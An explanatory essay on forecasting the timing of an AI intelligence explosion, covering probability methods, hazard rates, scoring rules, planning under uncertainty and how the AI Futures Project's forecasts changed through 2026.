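Nobody knows how many breakthroughs are missing, but a forecast can include that uncertainty. Someone might think there is a 50% chance that AI research needs none, a 30% chance that it needs one and a 20% chance that it needs two. If the chance of making one breakthrough by the end of 2039 is 66% and the chance of making two is 28%, the chance that every needed breakthrough has been made by then is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.66 + 0.2 × 0.28, or about 75%.

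### When the rate is unknown

The 8% is itself a guess. Suppose the true rate is either 2% or 14% a year, with equal odds. The average is still 8%, but the chance of one breakthrough in 13 years falls from 66% to about 55%.

The probability falls because, when only one breakthrough is needed, raising the rate adds less to the chance than lowering it by the same amount takes away. At 8% a year, the chance over 13 years is 66%. At 14% it is 86%, which is 20 points higher, and at 2% it is 23%, which is 43 points lower. The gain is smaller because the chance levels off as it approaches 100%.

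A forecaster should also revise their estimate of the rate as time passes without success. Suppose there are 200 possible worlds, 100 with each rate, and the rates never change. After 13 years, about 77 of the slow worlds but only about 14 of the fast ones would still lack the breakthrough, so a forecaster who hasn't seen it by then is probably in a slow world. In the next year it would arrive in about 1.5 of the 77 and 2 of the 14, which is 3.5 out of 91, or about 4%.

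When an explosion needs several breakthroughs, uncertainty about the rate can raise its probability instead of lowering it. Three breakthroughs in 13 years are very unlikely at a rate of 8% a year but quite possible at 14%.

| Breakthroughs needed by the end of 2039 | Rate is 8% | Rate is 2% or 14% | Rate starts at 8% and grows by a tenth each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 66% | 55% | 88% |
| Two | 28% | 29% | 61% |
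| Three | 8% | 14% | 31% |

This is another case of related steps. Finding one breakthrough quickly is evidence of a high rate, which makes the next one more likely.

### Where a yearly rate comes from

The most direct source is the history of AI. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast with the forecasters Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the speakers count three big advances in the past ten years or so: mastery of complex games, then language, then abstract reasoning with coding and mathematics. At that rate, about four more would come by the end of 2039. But computing power for AI grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude over the same period. If that growth produced the advances, each took roughly a thousandfold increase. If computing power then grows only another thousandfold by the end of 2039, we should expect about one more advance.

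Counting past discoveries gives an even less reliable estimate when the discoveries are rarer. If researchers have made one discovery as important as the transformer in 12 years, the estimate is about 8% a year, but the true yearly chance could plausibly be anything from well under 1% to more than 35%. Whoever does the counting also has to decide which discoveries were as important as the transformer.

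Growth in research effort is another reason to adjust the rate. Suppose the yearly chance is 8% today and rises in proportion to the number of researchers. If that number grows by 23% a year, the recent growth rate of research and engineering staff across the sector, the chance of a breakthrough by the end of 2039 is 99%. That figure is far too optimistic if ideas get harder to find. A more cautious assumption is that each 1% increase in cumulative research brings the same chance of success. The yearly chance then stays constant if cumulative research grows at a steady percentage rate.

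Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) combines these considerations in a forecast of AGI, deliberately leaving out any judgement about how close AI has come to it. The basic version treats each calendar year as one attempt with a constant but unknown chance of success, as Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains.

The starting point is a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1 in n + 2 after n failures and no successes. AI research began in 1956, so by 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI and the chance for the next year was 1 in 66. That gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But in 1956, with no failures yet, the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and a 91% chance within ten.

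Davidson therefore replaces the 1 in 2 with a more sensible first-year chance of 1 in N. In his preferred version, the chance for the next year after n failures is:

1 / (N + n)

He chooses N using reference classes, or groups of similar past cases. Among 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that research fields had set out to achieve, the median took 75 years. After allowing for having picked successes, he takes this to suggest a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, with 1 in 50 as a reasonable optimistic figure. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. Inventions that transformed work and society are so rare that he puts the chance for AGI below 1 in 130.

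With N at 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%. Davidson gets 8% if he counts research effort instead of years, and 15% if he counts growth in computing power. His overall estimate, which allows for a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, is 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. This 8% covers 16 years, while Kokotajlo's 8% was for a single year. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* gives Davidson's estimates for later dates as 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. It also cites a survey of AI researchers that implied about 20% by 2036. The researchers could consider what AI could already do, which Davidson's method doesn't use.

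A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects that there was never a clear "first trial" of building AGI, so assigning it a probability makes no sense. Davidson replies that the trials are only a convenient way to describe uncertainty about how much work AGI will take. That answers the objection in principle, but the result still depends on the chance of success assigned to the first year. Changing that chance from 1 in 50 to 1 in 3,000 lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 12% to 0.5%, and no reference class resembles AGI closely enough to rule out either value.

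The formula may be more useful for a single missing ability. One example is overcoming catastrophic forgetting, the obstacle to continual learning known since 1989. If someone had given a solution an 8% chance in the first year, N would be 12.5. After 37 years without a full solution, the chance of one would be 2% in the next year and 21% by the end of 2039. But most of the relevant research is recent. If only the nine years since the transformer count as serious attempts, those chances rise to about 5% and 39%. Old failures are weak evidence when few people were trying, or when their computers were too slow to test ideas that might have worked.

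### If AI speeds up the search

A constant yearly chance of a breakthrough could be too low if AI speeds up research. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* points out that AI is best at work that resembles AI research, and suggests that a feedback loop could bring three to five years of progress in less than one. If the chance of a breakthrough is 8% in an ordinary year, it would be 28% in a year that brought four years of progress.

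Slower growth still makes a large difference. If the rate starts at 8% and grows by a tenth each year, it reaches 25% in 2039. As the last column of the table above shows, the chance of one breakthrough rises from 66% to 88%, and the chance of three from 8% to 31%. The increase is largest when an explosion needs several breakthroughs, because the later ones arrive while the rate is high.

Mathematics has already gone through such a change. Davidson's figure of 1 in 170 described how often human mathematicians settled well-known conjectures. It was a poor guide to 2026, when AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. But a new learning method is harder to check than a proof, and faster search may not find the kind of new concept Ord thinks is missing.

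It also matters when AI starts to help. Suppose AI can't speed up the search until researchers have found a first breakthrough, such as a way to learn from experience, and that it then triples the rate from 8% to 24%. The chance of two breakthroughs by the end of 2039 rises from 28% to 51%. The chance of the first stays at 66% because the speed-up comes only after it.

### How the requirements fit together

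Both methods need a list that separates what an explosion requires from what would only help, and shows which items depend on one another.

| Capability | Who thinks it is missing | Does an explosion need it? | How it depends on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering without human repairs | METR; Hong | Yes | Makes the search for everything else cheaper |
| Research taste | Kirgis and colleagues; Owen and Bye | Yes, though many cheap trials can replace some of it | Automated engineering allows more trials |
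| New concepts or a new approach | Ord; Sutton; LeCun; Byrnes | Disputed: Patel expects search to be enough | Could provide several of the other abilities at once |
| Continual learning | Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably not, if notes and frequent retraining work | Would help with long projects and research taste |
| Sample efficiency | Epoch AI | Perhaps, for decisions that only full-size training runs can test | Matters less if small experiments predict large ones |
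| Judgement without clear scores | Tadepalli, tentatively | Some, to decide what to measure | Overlaps with research taste |
| Fast enough progress on fixed chips | Unsettled: estimates of r are close to 1 | Yes, for a software intelligence explosion | Better research taste helps, and more chips could make up for slow progress |
| Cheap, capable robots | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Not to start | Would help to build chip factories later |

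Multiplying the probabilities for all eight rows would be a mistake, because not every row is certain to be required. Robots don't belong in the product, and continual learning belongs only to the extent that workarounds fail. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that AI research needs continual learning, and a 50% chance that continual learning arrives by the end of 2039, would use a factor of 0.85 for that row (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5). If the need were certain, the factor would be 0.5.

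Rows with a common cause also need a joint estimate. If continual learning and sample efficiency each have a 60% chance and are independent, the chance of both is 36%. If a single new learning method would provide both, and nothing else would provide either, the chance of both is 60%. Research taste and judgement on tasks without clear scores overlap so much that counting both at full weight would lower the probability twice for the same weakness.

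Davidson also tried models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. They gave a much lower chance of AGI in the first decades of AI research but a similar chance in the years up to 2036, because by 2020 nobody could say how many of the achievements remained. Any forecast that starts from this table faces the same uncertainty about how many breakthroughs remain. Two forecasters will disagree far more if one is sure that three are missing and the other is sure that none are than if they only prefer different yearly rates.

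## How to state an uncertain transition date

Adding up yearly chances or multiplying requirements produces a spread of possible dates, but most people ask forecasters for a single transition date. This is the date on which AI crosses a stated threshold, such as the Superhuman AI Researcher. A forecaster can state the same belief about this date in several ways, and the choice can make the belief sound early or late.

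### One belief, several descriptions

Imagine a forecaster who, in December 2026, pictures 100 equally likely futures and writes down when the transition happens in each.

| Period | Futures with the transition in this period | Total so far | Futures still waiting at the start | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8 | 8 | 100 | 8.0% |
| 2028 | 12 | 20 | 92 | 13.0% |
| 2029 | 10 | 30 | 80 | 12.5% |
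| 2030 | 8 | 38 | 70 | 11.4% |
| 2031 | 7 | 45 | 62 | 11.3% |
| 2032 | 5 | 50 | 55 | 9.1% |
| 2033–2039 | 20 | 70 | 50 | About 7% a year |
| 2040 or later | 15 | 85 | 30 | – |
| Never | 15 | – | – | – |

The second column gives the yearly probabilities. The most likely single year, called the mode, is 2028. The "total so far" column is the cumulative curve, which shows the probability of a transition by the end of each year. This forecaster gives a 70% chance of a transition by the end of 2039.

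The hazard rate is the chance that the transition happens in a given year if it hasn't happened before. In today's forecast, the chance of a transition in 2031 is 7%, and the chance that none happens before then is 62%. If none has happened by the start of 2031, the chance for that year is therefore 7 out of 62, or about 11%. Hazard rates are useful for checking whether a forecast makes sense, because the forecaster has to explain why they rise or fall. Here they fall after 2028, which might reflect a belief that growth in chip spending will slow.

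A quantile is the date when the cumulative curve reaches a given percentage. If transitions are spread evenly within each year, the 25% date is the middle of 2029, and the 50% date, or median, is the end of 2032. The 75% date is after 2039. There is no 90% date, because the transition happens in only 85 of the 100 futures.

"Never" needs its own row. It covers a permanent ban, a disaster that ends AI research, and the possibility that progress doesn't accelerate. A forecaster who considers only futures in which the transition happens will give an earlier median, August 2031 instead of the end of 2032. If "never" has any probability, there is also no meaningful average date.

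### What a single year leaves out

Ord's Forethought essay *Broad Timelines* uses a real forecast to show how much a single number can leave out. In early 2026, Kokotajlo published a distribution for when Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive. The mode was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. The median was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to after 2050.

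Someone who heard "2028" would have expected the transition that year, which Kokotajlo considered unlikely. "Four years" is not much better, since Ord thinks almost everyone would take it to mean three to five years. He suggests that a policymaker who understood the whole curve would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when the transition would happen. On Kokotajlo's forecast, it could come anywhere from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a one in five chance that it falls outside that range. Ord admits that "no idea" undersells the forecast but still prefers it to "four years".

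He also divides the same forecast by US presidential terms, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. This implies a hazard rate of about 15% a year from 2029 to 2033 and 10% a year from 2033 to 2037. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, discussing their model, says there is reason to expect such a fall because growth in computing power and research staff is expected to slow over time. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates much earlier, but the early-2026 curve is still a good example of how little one can learn from the peak.

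A named year can also damage a forecaster's reputation. In 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how an intelligence explosion might unfold. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says the story's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He adds that a vaguer story is more likely to come true but gives readers less to examine. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Many news outlets still reported 2027 as a prediction, and Ord expects people to dismiss the whole subject if that year passes without an intelligence explosion.

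Ord's distribution is broader than Kokotajlo's. It is for transformative AI, by which he means AI that dramatically changes civilisation. His median is 2038, his 80% interval runs from three years to 100 years, and he puts the chance within five years at about one in five. Those figures imply a hazard rate of about 4% a year at first, between 6% and 7% a year up to 2038, and less than 2% a year on average for the rest of the century and beyond. So Ord thinks the 2030s are the most likely decade, though his distribution gives only a little over a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2039.

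### When disagreement is a reason for breadth

Ord thinks nearly everyone should have a curve of this broad, lopsided shape, mainly because well-informed people disagree a great deal. To hold a narrow range, you would have to believe that hardly any of your peers judge the matter better than you do, when in fact a peer does so about half the time. He adds that the experts' own curves are broad. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their curves overlapped a lot, and Ord thinks averaging them would be a reasonable approach.

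Averaging forecasters' probabilities gives a different result from averaging their median dates. If one forecaster believes in a constant hazard rate of 30% a year and another believes in 3%, their medians are about 2 and 23 years away, with a midpoint of about 12. Averaging their probabilities with equal weight gives a median only about five years away, because by then the 30% forecaster is 85% sure that the transition has happened and the 3% forecaster is 15% sure, which averages to 50%. The combined 80% interval runs from seven months to 53 years, and most of that breadth comes from the disagreement between them.

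This depends on trusting the two equally, but people who disagree are not always equally reliable. One test is to compare what each side predicted before the evidence came in. If people who expected an early explosion gave some result a 40% chance, and people who expected a late one gave it 10%, then seeing that result should multiply the odds in favour of the early side by four, which would turn equal trust into 80% to 20%.

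METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed separates the two sides less than it seems to. Lifland and colleagues called the acceleration due to AI "very unexpected", and Greenblatt had also expected much less. If the early side had given it a 10% chance and the late side 5%, someone who trusted both equally should shift only to 67% for the early side and 33% for the late side. And if Tadepalli is right that many people with late dates already expected AI research to be automated soon, they may have given it the same chance as the early side did, and then trust shouldn't shift at all.

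Staff at an AI company know things about its next model that outsiders can only guess, which can make their forecasts better informed. But people who expect an early explosion are more likely to take a job there, so agreement among the staff is partly a result of who applied. Their inside knowledge may also reveal a lot about next year but very little about whether AI will still lack some essential concept in 2033.

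Counting forecasters is a poor way to set the weights. Ten forecasters who all extrapolate METR's time horizons provide closer to one independent opinion than ten, and forecasters who have already moved their dates towards everyone else's add less information than they appear to.

Ord's argument is therefore strongest for later dates, where nobody has privileged evidence and the sides haven't yet made predictions that can be checked. It is weaker for the next year or two. Someone with good reason to trust one set of measurements could reasonably hold a precise view about 2027 and a very uncertain one about the 2030s.

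### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot forecast in *Science* that if the human population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

The usual models of the time assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that people, who can communicate and cooperate, do better the more of them there are. Larger populations would then grow at a faster percentage rate:

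dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k)

N is the population, and a and k are constants. Software improved by AI researchers follows an equation of the same form when r is above 1. The solution is:

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

They fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best fit had k = 0.99, K = 179 billion and t₀ = 2026.87, and the estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. Because k is so close to 1, the curve's population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until t₀, so it doubles each time the remaining years halve. In 1960, with 67 years left, the curve gives 2.8 billion people, and the true figure was roughly 3 billion.

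*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that the exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that his paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way.

At the start of 2026, the curve gave a population of about 205 billion. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) puts the actual population at around 8.3 billion and notes that many countries now worry about falling birth rates. Cohen's explanation is that people chose to have fewer children.

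The growth rate fell behind the curve long before the total did. According to David Roodman's 2020 analysis for Open Philanthropy, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. The curve requires a growth rate of about 1 divided by the number of years left, which is 1.7% in 1968, 2.1% in 1980 and 2.9% in 1993. So from 1980 on, staying on the curve would have taken faster growth than the world has ever had. But the population had built up a lead by growing faster than the curve in the 1960s. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds it still ahead of schedule in 1994, 26 years after the growth rate peaked.

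Anyone who extrapolates a date from an accelerating AI trend can make the same check. If the latest doubling took as long as the one before, there is already reason to doubt the date, even if capabilities are still on the curve.

The margin of error, five and a half years either way, is another warning. It described how precisely the data fixed the date if the equation was correct, and left out the chance that it wasn't. The estimate seemed to converge, but that didn't make it more reliable. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The error would have shrunk as the data improved, but all three predictions would have relied on the same wrong equation.

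Von Foerster probably knew this. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really believe in an infinite population. His paper proposed a remedy, cutting the average family to slightly more than two children. Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the paper with him, describes it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that past data can't predict a system that regulates itself. An AI boom is also such a system, because voters, investors and governments can all react to an acceleration, and a curve fitted to past data leaves those reactions out.

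Roodman fitted a similar equation, with random shocks added, to the output of the world economy since 10,000 BC. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the calculated chance that output would never explode was 1 in 10^69. That chance assumes the equation holds. Roodman's own tests found that growth was faster in the nineteenth century than the equation predicts, and has been slower since 1990. For someone who thinks the equation has a 20% chance of holding, almost all of the probability of "never" should come from the 80% chance that it doesn't.

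An infinite value can sometimes make sense, however. The AI Futures Project's model lets METR's time horizon become infinite, and a physicist objected in the project's discussion that this was unphysical. Kokotajlo answered with a toy model in which AI starts each task with a lead but gains less from each extra hour than a person does. If the lead is 10 points, and a person gains 2 points an hour to the AI's 1, the person catches up after 10 hours, which is the AI's time horizon. If the AI improves to 1.9 points an hour, the horizon is 100 hours. At 2 points an hour the person never catches up, so the horizon is infinite even though the lead and both rates are finite. The physicist replied that real performance levels off with time, and that AI would count as superhuman long before that point. Kokotajlo agreed that performance levels off but said the conclusion still holds. If so, an infinite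 horizon describes something that could happen, unlike an infinite population, but a date read off the curve would still be no more reliable than the curve itself.

### Forecasts with conditions attached

Reactions like these are one reason to check what a forecast assumes. Lifland and colleagues expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Anyone predicting when it will actually arrive also has to account for the chance of a slowdown.

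For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance of a transition by 2030 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and think a slowdown 30% likely. The overall chance is:

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

The forecaster's median date is before the end of 2030 if nobody slows down, but after the end of 2030 when the forecast allows for a possible slowdown. Both statements are correct, so two people who each quote a different one could seem to disagree when they don't.

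The 60% in the formula is the chance of a transition by 2030 given no slowdown. It is easy to overestimate because a slowdown is more likely when an explosion looks close. Suppose that, of 100 possible worlds, 60 are "fast", meaning they would have a transition by 2030 if left alone, and 40 are "slow". If slowdowns are equally common in both groups, affecting 18 fast worlds and 12 slow ones, then 42 of the remaining 70 worlds are fast, which gives the 60%. But if slowdowns affect 27 fast worlds and only 3 slow ones, just 33 of the remaining 70 are fast. The overall chance, still with 20% under a slowdown, then falls from 48% to 39%.

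A model that leaves politics out estimates what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. This differs from what the formula requires, which is an estimate of what will happen in the worlds where nobody actually does.

### Dates that keep receding

A forecaster who believes in a constant hazard rate should always predict that the transition is the same number of years away, though people often make fun of such predictions. At 8% a year, the median is always about 8.3 years away, since 0.92^8.3 is about 50%. If nothing has happened after ten years, the median date will be ten years later than it was at the start. There is a 43% chance that nothing happens for ten years, so this would not be very surprising.

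The median can move later even faster when the hazard rate falls over time. If the forecaster in the first table sees no transition by the end of 2029, 70 of the 100 futures remain. Half of those have a transition by the spring of 2038, so over three years the median moves more than five years later, even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. The share of futures with no transition at all rises from 15% to 21%.

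A better test of a forecaster is whether their revisions to a forecast on a fixed question are predictable. With a constant 8% hazard rate, the chance of a transition by the end of 2039 is 66.2% today. There is an 8% chance that in a year this figure will be 100%, because the transition will have happened, and a 92% chance that it will be 63.2%, because there will be one year less for it to happen. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 66.2%. The forecast will therefore fall slightly in most years and may jump in one, but the expected revision is zero.

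A forecaster whose expected upward and downward revisions don't balance should change the forecast now. Someone who says 50% today but expects next month's news to raise it to 60% already believes something closer to 60%. This rule applies to probabilities but not to median dates, which usually move later as time passes without a transition.

In 2025 the AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates later, and in early 2026 they moved them earlier in an update subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The update moved Lifland's median for the Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030. We would expect forecasters who react to evidence to revise in both directions, although a few revisions can't show that they react by the right amount.

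New evidence should also narrow a forecast on average. When a reader asked whether another year of data would reduce the uncertainty, one of the group's forecasters replied that it should in expectation, "or else we're messing something up". But if progress looks slower than expected, the probability spreads out over many more years, and the forecaster can end up less certain than before.

### Scoring a forecast

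Once the transition has happened, a forecaster's distribution can earn a score, which is fairer than asking whether the median was right. The simplest method, the logarithmic score, looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

score = log₂(probability)

A perfect score is 0, and each halving of the probability costs one point.

Suppose Ben holds the distribution in the first table, and Anna is much more confident. She puts 20% on 2027, 50% on 2028, 20% on 2029, 5% on 2030, 1% on 2031 and 4% on everything else, including "never".

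| What happens | Anna's probability | Ben's probability | Anna's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition in 2028 | 50% | 12% | −1.0 | −3.1 |
| Transition in 2031 | 1% | 7% | −6.6 | −3.8 |
| No transition by the end of 2030 | 5% | 62% | −4.3 | −0.7 |

Anna's confidence improves her score if she is right and lowers it sharply if she is wrong. Ben's score is never very good or very bad. The last row matters because forecasts of a distant event can be scored before it arrives. If judges waited for the transition before scoring, they could credit people who correctly expected it early but could never penalize those who expected it too soon.

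Exaggerating lowers a forecaster's expected score under this rule. A forecaster who believes that a transition by 2035 is 70% likely can expect an average score of −0.88 by saying 70%, but −1.10 by saying 90%, because the loss if the transition comes after 2035 outweighs the gain if it comes by then.

The logarithmic score gives no credit for a near miss. If the transition comes in 2031, a forecaster who put 60% on 2030 and 5% on 2031 scores the same as one who put 60% on 2027 and 5% on 2031. The ranked probability score fixes this by comparing the forecaster's cumulative probability with the outcome at the end of every year and adding up the squared errors. From 2027 to 2030 the outcome is zero, because the transition has not happened. The forecaster who favoured 2027 was wrong by 0.6 in all four years, for a penalty of 1.44, while the one who favoured 2030 was wrong by 0.6 only in 2030,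 for a penalty of 0.36. Their remaining penalties are equal if they agreed about the years after 2031.

One event is only one piece of evidence about who forecasts well. If the transition comes in 2028, Anna will have given that outcome about four times the probability Ben did, so someone who had trusted them equally should raise Anna's share of their trust from 50% to about 81%.

Scores also show how much a forecast would lose if 2027 ended without AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave about a 10% chance that such AI would arrive by the end of 2027, so he would lose only 0.15 points. His group's November forecasts range from 35% to 65%, and they would lose between 0.6 and 1.5 points.

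### Planning without a date

People have to act before forecasts can be scored. Ord warns against two mistakes that are common in government. One is to treat uncertainty as permission to assume the most convenient date, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait until the date is clear, when only the crudest responses will be left.

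Ord recommends a portfolio of efforts instead. Some people should prepare for AI that arrives soon, when the world is least ready, and he thinks governments and universities do far too little of this. Others should take on work that needs five years or more, such as founding a research field, building an organisation or rising through a government department. In 2009, for example, he helped to start Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It now has more than 10,000 members, and he says this gives it thousands of times the impact he would have had alone.

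The chance that transformative AI arrives before a slow project produces results reduces the project's expected value, but often by less than people think. Ord reckons that a book takes about five years to have an effect. If there is a one in five chance of transformative AI in that time, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 figures, a project that produces results in January 2033 would keep only 37%, so it would have to be 2.7 times as good as one that produces them immediately. Ord guesses that, after this adjustment, a person's best option remains the best about half the time if it takes five to ten years.

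Late dates also require different plans. If transformative AI comes in 2035, the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, other companies may lead the field, and China may have a strong chip industry of its own. Ord concludes that people who take such dates seriously should be slower to compromise their principles to please whoever is in charge today and spend less time on daily AI news.

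One reply to the essay accepts the broad distribution but argues that most people should still plan for early dates, because effort aimed at those dates does more good. Fewer people are working on the problem now, the near future is easier to plan for because less will have changed, and an early explosion would be more dangerous. Work aimed at early dates also tends to remain useful if AI comes late, while a ten-year project is of little use if AI comes in two years.

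How much leverage early work needs depends on the probabilities. Ord gives a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years and an 80% chance that it takes longer. If each kind of work were useful only in its own case, early work would have to do more than four times as much good per hour to be the better choice. The reply gives about a 50% chance that AI fully automates AI research within five years, and at those odds any advantage in leverage is enough. The two forecasts use different thresholds for AI progress, but much of the disagreement about planning still comes from the forecasts.

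Ord agrees that present neglect makes early work more valuable, sometimes by more than the chance of being too late lowers the value of slow work. Whether early work will stay useful is the hardest point to settle. A safety test for today's models might still be useful in 2037, but an alliance with today's leading company might not, and a public campaign built on a 2028 deadline could do harm if the transition doesn't come that year.

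Even if early work has the advantage, that doesn't mean everyone should do it. The hundredth team preparing for 2028 will probably add less than the tenth did, while the first team preparing for 2038 may be able to choose the best projects. An individual can reasonably prepare for one date, but a funder making a hundred grants has less reason to commit them all to the same one.

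## Published forecasts and how they have changed

The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed forecasts of an intelligence explosion, along with the mathematical model behind them. Its forecasters moved their predicted dates later during 2025 and earlier three times in 2026. The last change, in November, followed a finding that their model had given less than a 4% chance.

### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

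The model's main quantity is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company trains on twice as many chips with algorithms three times as efficient, effective compute is six times as high. The forecasters estimate how fast effective compute will grow and how much of it each milestone needs.

The first stage gives a date for the Automated Coder. In the original version, the forecasters extended METR's time-horizon trend and guessed what horizon an Automated Coder would have. The AI Futures Project reports that in early 2026 Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought necessary, at 80% reliability, from three years of work to one, and his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. If the best AI then had an 80% horizon of one hour, and a working year has 2,000 hours, reaching three years would take 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old pace.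 Reaching one year would take 11 doublings, or 44 months at the new pace. Together, the two changes would bring the date forward by about two years.

The full model adjusts this simple extrapolation for slower growth in chips and staff, which pushes the date back, and for help from AI, which brings it forward. Each doubling of the horizon may also take less progress than the one before. The forecasters give a range for every uncertain input and run the model many times with values from those ranges, so the forecast is a spread of dates.

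In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, coding uplift and revenue. They found that the leading company's revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it built an Automated Coder. Suppose that is $1 trillion a year. Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion a year in September 2026 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). If it grows sixfold a year, the middle of the range the forecasters use, it would pass $1 trillion in the spring of 2028.

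In the second stage, the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher depends mainly on how quickly AI's research taste catches up with the best human's. For the same progress in AI models, taste improves about 30% faster under Kokotajlo's setting than under Lifland's.

In the third stage, AI with better taste finds better algorithms, which produce AI with even better taste. In December 2025, Lifland's version of the model gave a 43% chance that AI would go from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years. He raised this to 60% in his own forecast, mainly because *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* leaves out automated chip-making and the wider economy. In August the group corrected the model so that better algorithms have no effect until a company has trained a new AI model with them, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

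### From April 2025 to November 2026

The dates below are medians, except those for November 2026. They don't all refer to the same milestone, because the group changed what it forecast. The "superhuman coder" it forecast in 2025 was slightly more capable than the Automated Coder.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 | – |
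| Winter 2025–26 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in early to mid-2032 | A new model, in which AI speeds up research less before it automates coding |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder in November 2027 | Automated Coder in January 2030 | Uplift and revenue, as well as time horizons |
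| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, probably in 2027 | The same | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set the story of *AI 2027* in the year they considered most likely. While they were writing it, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile for speed.

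The new model of December 2025 pushed back the median forecast for full coding automation by three to five years. Most of the change came from improvements to the model rather than from developments in AI. Some news articles treated it as a reversal, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, answered that their views had shifted gradually. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had worked with the group on *AI 2027*, says the group moved towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025 and then abruptly returned to earlier ones in early 2026.

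Lifland's forecasts show how hard it is to correct for a model's unknown mistakes. In April 2025 the group's model gave December 2028 as the arrival date for a superhuman coder. Lifland chose 2030 instead to allow for undiscovered errors, and in August 2026 he was still glad he had. But he now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and that system could also do all the coding. If he is right, the model's date was too late and his correction made the forecast less accurate.

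In August, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. But the forecasters admitted they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of a simple uplift calculation before he set his inputs. METR's report surprised all of the forecasters three months later.

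### The November 2026 revision

Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. That estimate put AI's contribution five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's version of the model, which forecast the fastest progress of the three versions, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

The forecasters then estimated the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

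| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extend the recent pace of improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much uplift each extra point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
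| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, at a constant growth rate | Mid-2028 |

The two dates for research taste differ in whether the forecasters allowed for uncertainty in the inputs. The two dates for uplift per point depend on how much AI was already helping a year earlier. If AI was hardly helping then, all of the speed-up is recent, and the date is July.

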